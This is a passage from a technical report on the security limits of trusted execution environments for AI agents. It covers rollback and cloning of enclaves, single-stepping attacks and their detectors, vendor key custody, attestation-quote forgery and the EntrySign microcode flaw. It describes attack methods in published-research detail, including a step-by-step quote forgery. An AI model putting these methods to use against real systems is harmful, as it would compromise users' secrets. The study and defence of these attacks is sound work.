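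Seshadri and colleagues note that a malicious kernel can uninstall itself when a challenge arrives, and their detector will then miss it. No improvement to the checksum can fix this. The guarantee covers only the program that starts immediately after the test, which must run alone, with the highest privileges and interrupts off. A short scan of a company's computers can meet these conditions, but an AI agent that runs for weeks, uses a network and depends on an operating system does not. A correct checksum also doesn't mean that the agent's data are private, since an operator can copy memory through an attached device without touching the code.

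### Faster processors and helper machines

A deadline only works if the verifier knows how fast the host is. Take the earlier example and suppose that an honest step takes 50 cycles. An honest 3 GHz machine finishes 100 million steps in 1.667 seconds. A cheating one needs 51 cycles per step and takes 1.7 seconds. But if the cheat installs a 3.06 GHz processor, which is 2% faster, then

51 × 100,000,000 ÷ 3,060,000,000 ≈ 1.667 seconds

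and the deadline no longer tells the two apart. Running the loop for longer doesn't help. It makes the delay larger compared with network noise, but the faster processor's savings grow at the same rate. By the same reasoning, a processor a little over 1% faster would have hidden the attack that Seshadri and colleagues measured.

Using a helper machine is even simpler. The host can run any code and forward the challenge to a faster computer that holds a clean copy of the original code. At 4 GHz, the helper finishes the calculation in 1.25 seconds, leaving about 0.4 seconds to send the answer back.

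Pioneer rules out both possibilities by assumption. The verifier has to know the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay. The attacker may control all the software but must not change the hardware, and the host must not be able to contact any other machine during the test. The paper suggests connecting the host to the verifier with a cable, or configuring the network switches so that the host's messages can reach only the verifier. A company can meet these conditions with its own computers, but a cloud customer can't, because the operator chooses the processors and runs the network.

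A hardware vendor could defeat the test in ways that are harder to detect than an operator's. The vendor can make a chip that reports an ordinary model number but runs slightly faster, or one that executes the cheat's extra instructions without taking extra time. An operator who overclocks a processor or swaps in a better model is limited to existing parts, and a verifier might allow for the fastest one on the market.

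The vendor also knows more about the processor than the people writing the test. Seshadri and colleagues wanted a checksum loop that left the processor no idle capacity for a cheat to use, but Intel had not published the necessary details of how its chip broke down instructions. They had to use trial and error, and in some places they could still add do-nothing instructions without slowing the loop. They also had no proof that their checksum code was the fastest possible.

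Even the deadline depends on the vendor. The verifier finds it by timing a trusted machine with the same kind of processor, using an accurate simulator, or looking up a published figure. If a vendor sold everyone chips with hidden spare speed, the first method, and probably the others, would produce a deadline that leaves time to cheat.

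## Enclaves that watch for interruption and copying

A TEE stops the platform operator from reading an enclave's memory, but the operator's software still controls when the enclave runs, how many copies start, and which saved files it gets back after a restart. An enclave can check for misuse of these powers, sometimes with help from the processor or other machines.

### Three guesses at a PIN

Suppose an enclave guards an account with a four-digit PIN and locks the account after three wrong guesses. Someone guessing blindly has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so this one keeps the count of wrong guesses in a file on the operator's disk. It encrypts the file with a key that only this program on this processor can obtain, so the operator can't edit the count.

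The operator can still keep an old copy of the file. After three wrong guesses, the operator shuts the enclave down, restores the copy from before the first guess, and restarts it. The old file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the enclave allows three more guesses. With this rollback attack, the operator can try every PIN in 3,334 rounds.

The operator can also start many enclaves from the same file at once, each of which allows three guesses. This is called cloning, or forking, and it has uses beyond guessing. For example, two copies of a shopping agent, each unaware of the other, could both spend the same budget.

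Interruption gives the operator a subtler way to find the PIN. If the enclave compares the guess with the PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first mismatch, a longer comparison means more correct digits. An operator who interrupts the enclave after every instruction can count the instructions and find the digits one by one, with at most 10 guesses for each, or 40 in all instead of 10,000. Combined with rollback, the attack takes only 14 rounds.

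This last technique, single-stepping, became widely available to researchers with SGX-Step, an open-source tool that interrupts an SGX enclave with the processor's timer. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) reports that in SGX-Step's original tests, more than 97% of interrupts arrived during the first instruction after the enclave resumed. The rest arrived before the enclave had done anything, and later versions of the tool could recognize and discard those. No interrupt skipped an instruction, so the count of executed instructions was exact. Researchers have used such counts to extract complete keys from several popular cryptographic libraries in a single run.

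Programmers can prevent the leak by writing code whose instructions and memory accesses never depend on a secret. Intel's guidance for SGX leaves this to them. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, considers it feasible, though easy to get wrong, for a small application or a cryptographic library, but infeasible for all the software in a virtual machine. This is a good reason to want an enclave that detects when somebody is stepping through it.

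### Déjà Vu

In 2017 an SGX enclave could not directly detect that the operating system had interrupted it, and it could get the time only through that same operating system. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Privileged Side-Channel Attacks in Shielded Execution with Déjà Vu*, had the enclave build its own clock. One thread of the enclave does the work while another counts in a loop. The working thread reads the count at selected points in the program. If the count has risen too much since the previous point, something probably interrupted the working thread.

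An operator could defeat this by pausing the counting thread as well. To prevent that, the counting loop runs inside a transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor either completes as a unit or cancels entirely. Some Intel processors support transactions through a feature called TSX. An interruption very probably cancels the transaction, and the counting thread can detect this.

Chen and colleagues measured precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of interruptions that raised an alarm). Both were at least 0.94 for the working thread. For the clock thread, recall was at least 0.95, but precision could be as low as 0.78, so up to 22 of every 100 alarms were false. The slowdown was typically less than 4% on standard test programs.

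Missing 6% of interruptions matters little against an operator who steps through thousands of instructions. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten in a row would be 0.06¹⁰, less than one in a trillion. But some attacks now need only one or two interruptions per run, and the misses matter much more against those.

The harder problem is that a correct alarm only means that something interrupted the enclave, and operating systems interrupt programs all the time, to handle a network packet or to give another program a turn. Chen and colleagues assume a contract in which the operator promises to keep interruptions rare, for example by reserving a processor core for the enclave. An enclave that detects a breach can then shut itself down or replace its keys. That is reasonable if the operator has agreed to the contract, but an ordinary cloud customer has no such promise. Constable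 and colleagues call detectors based on interrupt rates impractical because a harmless burst of interrupts sets them off.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX* (2022) describes an attack that evaded existing detectors, including the TSX-based T-SGX, unless the user tolerated a large number of false alarms. The researchers also found that even a hypothetical detector monitoring every performance measure proposed in the literature could not tell their attack from a normal run.

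Déjà Vu also no longer works on many Intel processors, because it needs TSX, which is now disabled on them. A flaw in TSX helped attackers get around an unrelated protection in operating systems.

### AEX-Notify

Intel's researchers and several universities then designed a replacement that doesn't need a homemade clock. AEX stands for asynchronous enclave exit, which is what happens when an interrupt or a fault takes control away from an enclave. With AEX-Notify, which Intel has added to SGX, the processor tells the enclave about each exit:

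1. The enclave opts in and registers a handler, a short routine of its own.
2. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's state and hands control to the operating system, as before.
3. When the operating system resumes the enclave, the processor starts the handler instead of going straight back to the interrupted instruction.
4. The handler works out which instruction comes next and loads the code and data it needs into the processor's caches.
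5. The enclave continues from where it stopped.

The fourth step undoes a slowdown that SGX-Step relies on. A timer interrupt is too imprecise to hit one fast instruction reliably, so SGX-Step first forces the processor to do extra work on the next instruction, which gives the interrupt more time to arrive. Constable and colleagues report that the handler can protect 98.0% of the instructions in the 106 SGX program files they examined.

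AEX-Notify gives an enclave a reliable report of interruptions, if the processor works as Intel describes. It mainly uses the report to make stepping fail, and doesn't determine whether the operator meant any harm. An enclave could count the reports and quit after too many, but it would then have the same problem with false alarms as Déjà Vu. The enclave also receives the report only when it resumes, so it gets none if the operator never resumes it.

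In *AEX-NStep*, Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker does not need exact steps. They used hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a processor core, to run their own program alongside the enclave. By measuring how much the enclave competed with their program for the core, they could usually tell whether an interrupt had landed in the handler or in the enclave's real work. They also switched off the core's caches, which made the handler's preparations useless. They then managed to step single instructions of one common type 45% of the time, and averaging over many runs made up for the errors.

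The first target was a comparison like the PIN check above, guarding a six-letter secret. The attack still succeeded with AEX-Notify, but the number of interrupts it took rose from 73 to 3,493,950, and the time from less than a second to eight hours. An enclave that counted interruptions would have counted a very large number of them.

Their second attack would be much harder to notice. They looked for rare digital signatures in which the random number used for signing was unusually large, because the code then runs slightly longer. They timed their interrupts so that the code was interrupted at most once during an ordinary signature and twice during a revealing one. After 922,933 signatures and 5 hours 42 minutes, they had enough to recover the private key. Dutly and colleagues think that limiting the interrupt rate might stop the first attack but not this one. A low interrupt count is therefore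 weak evidence that nobody is spying on an enclave.

The best available defense against both is outside the enclave. Attestation can show whether hyperthreading is off, so a remote verifier can refuse to send secrets to a machine where it is on. This makes the attacks harder, though there may still be other ways to slow the enclave and time the interrupts.

### The rule in Intel TDX

Intel TDX has its own defense against stepping. The hypervisor can't start or resume a protected virtual machine directly. It has to ask the TDX module, a piece of Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode between the two. When an interrupt arrives, the module gets control first and applies a rule. The interruption counts as harmless if either

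- the virtual machine has moved forward in its code by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, so that it must have executed at least two, or
- at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter have passed since the virtual machine last started running.

Otherwise the module treats the interrupt as possible single-stepping. It blocks further interrupts, lets the virtual machine run between 1 and 32 more instructions, chosen at random, and only then reports the interrupt to the hypervisor. This prevents the hypervisor from tracking exactly how far the program has got. A false alarm does almost no harm, because the virtual machine only runs a few more of its own instructions. The rule can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one that shuts an agent down.

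Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, got past the rule by slowing down the processor core, which the operator can do while the timestamp counter keeps ticking at a constant rate. On their test machine, 4,096 ticks at the base frequency of 2.8 GHz last about 1.46 microseconds. A core running at that frequency completes 4,096 cycles in that time, but one slowed to 800 MHz completes only about 1,170. On the slowed core, entering the virtual machine, executing one instruction and leaving again used up the 4,096 ticks, so the module classified each step as harmless. In tests covering 1.26 million instructions, the attack never skipped one.

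The countermeasure itself also has a weakness. While the module executes its random number of extra instructions, it repeatedly accesses a data structure in memory. An attacker on another core can detect those accesses through the shared cache and estimate how many instructions the module executed. This attack, StumbleStepping, works even when the rule correctly triggers the countermeasure.

The researchers reported both problems to Intel in October 2023. According to *TDXDown* (2024), Intel's announcement about the attacks, version 1.5.06 of the module contains an updated rule. Intel scored the first problem 2.5 out of 10 for severity and said it posed very little risk in real environments. It declared StumbleStepping outside the scope of the defense and pointed out that the cryptographic libraries in the demonstrations had vulnerabilities. One of them has since been fixed, but a customer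 who runs ordinary software in a confidential virtual machine will have a lot of code with similar weaknesses.

Less than a year after the new rule became public, *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, August 2025) reported that it had stopped all known single-stepping attacks and presented a new one that defeated it. The researchers used their own virtual machine on the same computer to work out the countermeasure's internal state, including its supposedly unpredictable choices. They could then predict and steer what it did. Their steps were accurate more than 99.99% of the time, which is better than stepping without the countermeasure.

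AMD's confidential virtual machines (SEV) have had less protection. *SEV-Step* (2023), which introduced a tool for single-stepping them, points out that they have no trusted layer like the TDX module between them and the hypervisor. *Obelix* (September 2025) still listed no proposed countermeasure for SEV or for Arm's version.

The agent has no independent view in any of these cases. Intel's processor delivers the AEX-Notify report, and Intel's module applies the TDX rule without notifying the virtual machine when it detects a possible attack. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) notes that customers can review the module's source code but must trust that the version Intel signed is the one they reviewed. A vendor working with the operator could leave out the reports, and the agent would see nothing unusual.

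### Slowness seen from outside

Single-stepping slows a program down, and an outside party can measure the delay. The attack on OpenSSL in *TDXdown* made each signature about 100 times slower. Dutly and colleagues switched off the caches, which slowed the enclave by a factor of 275 to 500. The 2025 attack on TDX takes 3.7 milliseconds per step, or about 270 instructions a second on a processor that normally executes billions.

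*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, proposes that a program in a TEE send regular heartbeat messages to an outside party as it reaches certain milestones. Late heartbeats or repeated registrations would suggest an attack, and other participants could fine the operator. The post also proposes that Intel give TDX virtual machines a notice like AEX-Notify, so that each application could choose its response, such as assuming an attack once memory faults pass a set number.

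Heartbeats would catch an operator who stepped through every instruction, but a sensible attacker steps through only the few that handle the secret. At 3.7 milliseconds each, 1,000 instructions take 3.7 seconds, and a cloud server can stall for that long for ordinary reasons, such as an overloaded machine or live migration, in which the cloud company moves a running virtual machine to another computer for maintenance. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains that TDX pauses the virtual machine briefly during the move, and that the virtual machine does not detect any of the process.

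### Finding a twin

Live migration copies a protected virtual machine to another computer, so TDX has to make sure that the original and the copy never run at the same time. The TDX modules on the two computers enforce this, with help from a small protected virtual machine on each side. This guarantee against cloning doesn't require the agent to notice anything, but it relies on a lot of new code. Version 1.5 of the module, which introduced migration, is 34,862 lines longer than version 1.0. Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw in version 1.5 that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five.

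The migration rule covers a virtual machine that the operator moves through the official procedure. An operator can still start a second copy from the same original files. In *No Forking Way* (2023), Briongos, Karame and colleagues proposed CloneBuster, a way for an SGX enclave to detect such a copy of itself from inside. Programs on the same processor share a cache, and a program that fills part of it pushes out other programs' data. Each enclave repeatedly fills a part of the cache determined by its code and times how long it takes to read its data back. A copy fills the same part, so the two slow each other's reads and both can detect the conflict.

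This is a timing test, so an unrelated program that uses the cache heavily can disturb it. It also finds twins only on the same computer. That covers the main danger for the PIN enclave, because only the original processor can decrypt the saved file. But an agent that gets its secrets over the network could have a twin on another computer, which the test would miss.

A remote verifier is in a better position because it can decide how many copies get the secrets. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness in ordinary attestation. A quote describes an enclave at startup, but many programs load more code and settings later. Suppose a customer wants to run an AI application written in Python. The operator starts the approved Python interpreter, whose measurement is correct, and has it load a malicious library. The library then goes through attestation in the customer's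 name and receives the customer's secrets. Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on several existing systems.

SinClave addresses this by making each enclave a singleton. The verifier issues a one-time value, which goes into the enclave before it starts and gives each instance a different measurement. The verifier accepts each value only once, so an operator who starts two copies with the same value can get only one accepted. Recomputing the expected measurement takes little computation because the hash function, SHA-256, processes its input in 64-byte blocks. The verifier can store the result for the unchanging part and continue from there. SinClave also measures the program's files and configuration. In tests with real applications, its overhead was between 1.03% and 13.2%.

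This gives the enclave no information about twins. But a twin without the secrets can't do much harm, and the verifier doesn't have to interpret ambiguous timings.

### Counters on other machines

A singleton can still receive an old file after a restart. To detect rollback, the enclave needs to remember one number somewhere that the operator can't reset. The usual solution is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. With a counter, the PIN enclave would handle each guess like this:

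1. It writes a new encrypted file that includes the guess in the total and carries the next version number, say 42.
2. It asks the counter to move from 41 to 42 and waits for confirmation.
3. Only then does it reveal whether the guess was right.

After a restart, the enclave compares the version number in its file with the counter. If the operator has supplied file 41 and the counter is at 42, the enclave stops. The enclave must advance the counter before revealing the answer. Otherwise, the operator could read the answer, cut the power before the counter moved, and restart from file 41 without losing a guess.

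A counter doesn't stop cloning if the enclave checks it only at startup, because two copies can start from file 41 while the counter is at 41, and both will pass. If each copy has to move the counter from 41 to 42 before answering, only one can succeed. CloneBuster is designed to work with counters, for programs that would otherwise leave this gap.

The counter could be kept in the machine's own permanent memory, but such memory can be slow to write and wears out with frequent use. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) instead has enclaves on several computers keep counters for one another. Suppose there are three helpers and every update needs confirmation from two of them. After a restart, the enclave queries two helpers. Any two of the three include at least one that confirmed the last update, so the enclave receives the latest number even if one helper is offline. The enclave includes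 a fresh random number in its query so that it can reject old replies, as with quotes.

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) offers something similar as a cloud service. Several TEEs keep a record that programs can add to but nobody can delete from, and the cloud company can replace the machines running those TEEs without losing the record.

Unlike the interruption tests, a counter gives the enclave fairly clear evidence, because the evidence comes from outside the host. A genuine enclave can check the helpers' signatures with public keys in its code, just as the bank's agent could check the bank's confirmation. But the helpers' memory is also temporary. If one operator runs all three helpers and restarts them together, the count may be lost, so a careful design treats a complete restart as a failure that its owners have to resolve. Spreading the helpers among independent companies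 reduces this risk but makes each update slower. The operator can also cut the enclave off from the helpers. The enclave can't distinguish this attack from a network fault, so its only safe response is to stop accepting guesses.

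## What the chip maker can do with its keys and microcode

An enclave's defenses all depend on the hardware vendor, which certifies the keys and signs the microcode. There is no public evidence that Intel or AMD has used either power against a customer, but anyone who sends a secret to an agent in a TEE is relying on the vendor not to do so.

### Intel's two fused secrets

Intel burns two secrets into one-time fuses on each SGX processor. The root provisioning key lets the processor prove to Intel that it is genuine. The processor uses the root seal key to derive the keys that enclaves use to encrypt their own files, such as the file that stores the PIN enclave's count of wrong guesses.

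*Key Derivation*, a technical guide to SGX, explains that Intel generates every root provisioning key at random in a secure offline facility and keeps copies of them all in databases. When a processor asks for a certificate, Intel derives a key from its stored copy and checks that the processor has derived the same one. Another computer can't pass this check without the root provisioning key fused into that processor.

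Intel states on its support site that it removes all traces of each root seal key from its systems after burning it into the fuses, and its support staff gave a forum user the same answer. By this account, Intel has each key at first, so customers must rely on a deletion that no outsider can check. According to *Key Derivation*, however, the seal key originates inside the processor, in which case Intel never had it.

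Intel knew less under an older attestation scheme called EPID. Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, who worked at Intel, explain that the company never learned the private keys that individual processors used to sign. But Intel still decided which processors could join the scheme, so it could have admitted a false one.

### From the fuses to a quote

Servers have a longer chain of keys, because a server may contain several processors that need to act as one. Intel describes it in its documentation for these machines:

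1. When the server first starts, the microcode generates random platform keys, which all its processors share.
2. The microcode encrypts platform keys with a public key that belongs to Intel's registration service. Each processor signs the resulting file with a key derived from its own fused secret.
3. The registration service checks the signatures against its database of genuine processors and decrypts the platform keys.
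4. The service uses them to work out the public half of the server's certifying key, and issues a certificate for it.
5. On the server, an enclave written by Intel derives the private half from the same platform keys. It uses this to vouch for the attestation key.
6. Another Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, signs quotes with the attestation key.

TDX uses the same chain. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, the processor gives the virtual machine a report of its measurements, and the quoting enclave checks that the report came from the same computer before signing it. Every server with Xeon Scalable processors, even one with a single processor, must register before it can produce quotes that anyone will accept.

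In ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography, the public half of a key pair is calculated from the private half. So if Intel's service can derive the public half from the platform keys in the fourth step, it can also derive the private half, and presumably does so first. Intel then has, at least for a moment, what it needs to vouch for any attestation key in that server's name.

How long Intel keeps a server's platform keys depends on how the operator registers the server. With direct registration, Intel stores the keys in encrypted form, and the operator can undo this only by generating new keys. With indirect registration, the operator keeps the encrypted keys, and Intel uses them only long enough to issue a certificate. The certificate's CachedKeys field records which method the operator used, so a verifier can reject servers whose keys Intel stores. This check is worth doing, but it relies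 on Intel to report accurately what it stores.

A customer named Anandakumar asked on Intel's forum why the platform keys had to be sent to Intel, since enclaves also derive their sealing keys from them. An Intel employee first answered that the platform keys alone could not decrypt an enclave's files. Pressed further, she explained that the microcode creates separate root keys for provisioning and sealing, and that only the provisioning keys are sent to Intel.

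AMD's chain for SEV-SNP is shorter. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, signs the attestation report (AMD's equivalent of a quote) itself. It derives its signing key, the VCEK, from secrets fused into the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. An intermediate AMD key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies that intermediate key. Anyone can download the certificate for a particular chip and set of firmware versions from AMD's key service. To issue a certificate for new firmware on a chip it sold years ago, AMD must have either kept secrets from which it can derive the key or calculated a great many public keys in advance.

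Cloud companies can instead use a VLEK, a signing key that AMD's service derives from a seed it keeps for each company. AMD can certainly know this key.

| Secret | Does the vendor keep it? | What a holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key | Yes | pass another computer off as that processor when asking for a certificate |
| Intel root seal key | Intel says it deletes it | help decrypt files that enclaves saved on that processor |
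| Intel server's provisioning keys | Encrypted copy after direct registration; brief use after indirect | derive the server's certifying key |
| Intel server's seal keys | Intel says they stay on the server | help decrypt files that enclaves saved on that server |
| AMD chip secrets behind the VCEK | Hard to tell from outside | sign reports as that chip |
| AMD seed behind a VLEK | Yes | sign reports in that cloud company's name |
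| Either vendor's root signing key | Yes | certify processors that don't exist |

### A quote for code that never ran in a TEE

Suppose somebody has a server's certifying key and wants the payment key that the bank gives to its agent. They need no TEE, only an ordinary laptop:

1. They look up the measurement of the agent version that the bank has approved. This is just a hash, and it is often public.
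2. They generate a key pair of their own, and ask the bank for its random number.
3. They write a report by hand. It contains the approved measurement, up-to-date firmware versions, the bank's random number and their own public key.
4. They generate a second key pair to serve as the attestation key. With the certifying key, they sign the statement that a genuine quoting enclave would have needed for it.
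5. They sign the report with the new attestation key, attach the server's real certificates from Intel, and send everything to the bank.

The bank runs all the same checks it would run on a real quote. Each signature is mathematically valid, the random number is fresh, and the measurement is right. So the bank encrypts the payment key with the public key in the report, and the forger decrypts it.

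No better checking software would help. A signature scheme guarantees that

Verify(public key, message, Sign(private key, message)) = valid

for anyone who has the private key. The forger's bits follow exactly the same format and distribution as the real ones, which makes the forger a perfect imitator. Say the bank starts out 90% confident that it is dealing with a real TEE. It allows 9.9% for an impostor without the keys, and 0.1% for an impostor who has them. A valid quote rules out the impostors without keys, and Bayes' rule gives

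0.001 / (0.001 + 0.900) ≈ 0.0011

for the one who has them. The quote has been very useful, since total doubt has fallen from 10% to about 0.11%. But all of the remaining doubt concerns people who hold the keys, and their probability has gone up slightly.

It would be easier for the vendor to invent a processor. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* traces the certificates up to Intel's root and points out that only Intel holds the root keys. With those keys, Intel could certify a processor that doesn't exist and sign anything in its name. A verifier might notice two machines using one real server's identity at the same time, but it couldn't catch an invented server this way, because no other machine would be using that identity.

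Forgery also undermines the agent's best indirect evidence, the bank's signed confirmation. A forger can run an unmodified copy of the agent in an emulator, send the bank a forged quote on the agent's behalf, and pass the bank's genuine confirmation back to the agent. The agent then has a real message from an honest bank, but the message is wrong because the agent is not in a TEE.

Flashbots' *ZTEE* (2024), an essay on how to make chip supply chains trustworthy, identifies the same weak points: someone in the supply chain who keeps a copy of a hardware key, and an attestation service that issues fake certificates. Outsiders can sometimes get the keys too, by tapping a server's memory. Someone who broke the signature algorithm could forge quotes without stealing a key. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but they didn't name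 any algorithm, so the announcement doesn't show whether quotes are affected.

### EntrySign and the random-number instruction

A vendor that controls the microcode can leave the keys alone and instead issue a microcode update that changes what the agent's own instructions do. Vendors normally use these updates to fix bugs, and the processor accepts one only if the vendor has signed it.

In 2025 Google's security researchers disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw in how AMD's processors checked those signatures. Each update carries the public key needed to verify it. To check that this key is AMD's, the processor hashes it and compares the result with a value stored in the chip. AMD used AES-CMAC for the hash. AES-CMAC is a sound way for two people who share a secret key to authenticate messages, but anyone who knows the secret key can easily construct two inputs with the same output.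 AMD had used the same secret key across several generations of processors, and it was an example key printed in a NIST standard. The researchers made their own public key that hashed to AMD's value, and the processor then accepted updates they had signed.

For their demonstration they changed RDRAND, the instruction that programs use to get random numbers, so that it always returned 4. To keep anyone from using the demonstration as a weapon, they also made RDRAND flag the number as invalid so that properly written software would ignore it, a safeguard that a real attacker would leave out.

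The bank's agent creates its key pair inside the protected region from random numbers. If those numbers are always 4, the operator can calculate the same private key on any computer. The agent's code is unchanged, so its measurement is still correct, and the quote is genuine. When the bank encrypts the payment key with the agent's real public key, the operator can intercept the message and decrypt it.

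An agent would probably notice a long run of 4s. But altered microcode could instead encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key *K* that the attacker knows, and return the results:

*E*(*K*, 1), *E*(*K*, 2), *E*(*K*, 3), ...

If the cipher is secure, no practical test can distinguish the outputs from real random numbers without the key *K*, but anyone who has *K* can compute the whole sequence.

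Even an agent with a good key from elsewhere could lose it the first time it signed something. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a fresh random number *k*. With *h* as the hash of the message, *d* as the private key, and *r* and *s* as the two parts of the signature,

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* · *d*) mod *n*

Everyone can see *h*, *r*, *s* and *n*. Somebody who also knows *k* can rearrange this to get

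*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) · *r*⁻¹ mod *n*

so a single signature gives away the private key. Programmers can avoid this by calculating *k* from the message and the private key, which many libraries now do. Creating a new key still requires randomness, though, and inside a confidential virtual machine the processor is about the only source that the operator's software cannot influence.

Exploiting EntrySign required administrator control of the machine from outside any virtual machine, which a platform operator has by definition. While the flaw was open, an operator who knew of it could do what only AMD was supposed to be able to do. AMD fixed the check with an update, and a verifier can now require firmware versions that include the fix.

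This doesn't help against AMD itself, or against any vendor that signs a harmful update on purpose. A quote identifies microcode by a security version number, which need not increase with a new release, according to Intel's documentation. A vendor could therefore supply altered microcode to one customer's server without changing its quotes. Customers can't read the code in advance either, as Flashbots notes that nobody outside Intel can audit the microcode that implements SGX and TDX. Costan and Devadas pieced together their independent analysis, *Intel SGX Explained*, from research papers, Intel's manuals, a conference tutorial and two patents.

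Someone who controls the microcode can also extract keys. In March 2026 Mark Ermolov ran his own microcode on Intel's Gemini Lake processors, a low-power line, and extracted the Global Wrapping Key, which protects the secrets in the fuses. Intel cannot patch this, because the key is part of the hardware.

### Orders that nobody may talk about

A vendor that would never attack its customers voluntarily may still receive a legal order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that such orders can defeat a TEE. The essay focuses on the national security letter, a US government demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

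The first part of the argument is that a cloud company under orders can capture whatever passes through the systems it controls around the TEE, including the network and the firmware update process. The second part, which its author calls speculative, is that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, so a government could order them to hand over the keys for a particular machine. The cloud company and the chip maker could defeat the TEE together, but neither could do it alone.

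Based on Intel's documents, the speculative part looks fairly solid for provisioning keys, but the legal part is weaker. National security letters demand records, and a signing key doesn't fit that category well. A government would more likely need a court order, for which there is some precedent. In 2013 a US court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over its encryption keys, and its founder shut the service down. In 2016 another court ordered Apple to write and sign special software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the case didn't settle whether a company can be forced to sign code against its own customers.

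The keys would also be less useful than the essay suggests. A certifying key lets its holder impersonate a TEE, but it doesn't decrypt the memory of an agent that is already running, because the processor encrypts that memory with separate, temporary keys. The operator would have to set up a fake TEE and wait for someone to send it secrets, which might not take long if the agents restart often. An order to sign altered microcode would be worse, because the microcode could affect the real agent.

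The same essay quotes the best reply, from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before leaving for Apple in 2025. Glaze considers removing the host from the list of trusted parties a bad goal, because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. Glaze thinks the technology should instead make compelled disclosure too expensive, and argues that stealing from customers on demand makes no business sense when "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". One administrator can copy an ordinary virtual machine's memory in a few minutes, but copying it from a TEE requires people at two companies to cooperate and stay quiet.

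This argument is persuasive for routine surveillance, because each extra case adds people who might talk. It is less persuasive for a single important target, where a handful of employees under a gag order might be enough. According to the essay, the deterrent also depends on a particular legal and commercial setting and may not carry over to a server in another country. Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments* (2024) notes that people in the United States, Brazil and China have very different opinions of Intel and Huawei, so a system that depends on trusting one such company will exclude many of them.

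### Splitting a secret between vendors

Using several vendors can reduce dependence on any one of them, but only if the work is divided in the right way. According to the Ritual essay, adding independent machines helps integrity but hurts confidentiality. One honest machine is enough to reveal a wrong answer when three run the same calculation, but if all three hold the same secret, any dishonest one can leak it.

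Suppose each of three vendors has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If each vendor's machine has a full copy of the secret, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

which is nearly three times as bad as using one vendor. If the owner splits the secret so that a thief needs all three pieces, the chance falls to

0.05³ ≈ 0.0125%

or about one in 8,000. Putting the pieces back together to use them would undo this, so the machines have to work on the pieces separately. RSA signatures allow it. A signature on *h* is *h*ᵈ mod *n*, so the owner can choose two numbers that add up to the private key, *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂, and put one in an Intel machine and the other in an AMD machine. Each computes its own part, and anyone can multiply the parts:

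*h*^*d*₁ · *h*^*d*₂ = *h*^(*d*₁+*d*₂) = *h*ᵈ (mod *n*)

Neither machine ever has *d*. Each must also check for itself that the payment is within the owner's limits. Otherwise, a compromised machine could request the other's half of the signature for a payment that exceeds them.

The general technique, multi-party computation, extends to other calculations, but it is slow, like computing with encrypted functions. An agent's owner can split a payment key between vendors with little computation, but splitting the language model that reads the owner's mail would be so slow that, in practice, a single vendor's machines will process the mail unencrypted.

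The figure of one in 8,000 is also too optimistic, because the vendors aren't really independent. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so one government could send orders to all three. The Ritual essay recommends splitting data across jurisdictions for this reason.

### Open designs

A more ambitious reply is to build processors that outsiders can examine. Keystone, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is an open-source framework for making TEEs on processors that use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a license. A small open-source program called the security monitor does much of the isolation that Intel does in closed microcode. But somebody still has to manufacture the processor and give it a key, and the design of a chip that runs an open instruction set may be entirely closed.

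OpenTitan makes more of its hardware design public. It is a root of trust, a small chip or part of a chip that holds keys and checks a computer's software as it starts. Google announced in 2025 that production had begun. Flashbots groups it with the Cramium and Tropic Square chips as hardware whose makers publish much, but not all, of the design.

The published part of a design is usually the code that describes the chip's logic, while the layout, a layered image of every shape the factory prints, remains secret. Designers produce the layout with a kit of standard parts from the factory, whose confidentiality agreements cover both. In 2024 the most advanced public kit Flashbots could find was for a 130-nanometer process, when the best factories were at about 2. Making the same chip at 130 nanometers can cost 20 times as much as at 28 nanometers, a process that was itself far from new, and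 result in 5 to 10 times worse speed and power use. Designers also license some components, such as memory controllers, and have no right to publish them. Certification also encourages secrecy, since the Common Criteria standard for secure hardware gives credit for keeping a design confidential.

For these reasons, open hardware is a realistic choice for a small chip that guards keys, but not yet for a server that runs a large AI model. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* reports that academic TEE designs said to be more secure have not been used in industry, and that the group's own fully open TEE will take time. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which has the same goal, has a four-year program for a signing chip, but its full-scale TEE still needs a feasibility study.

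### Keys that the factory never had

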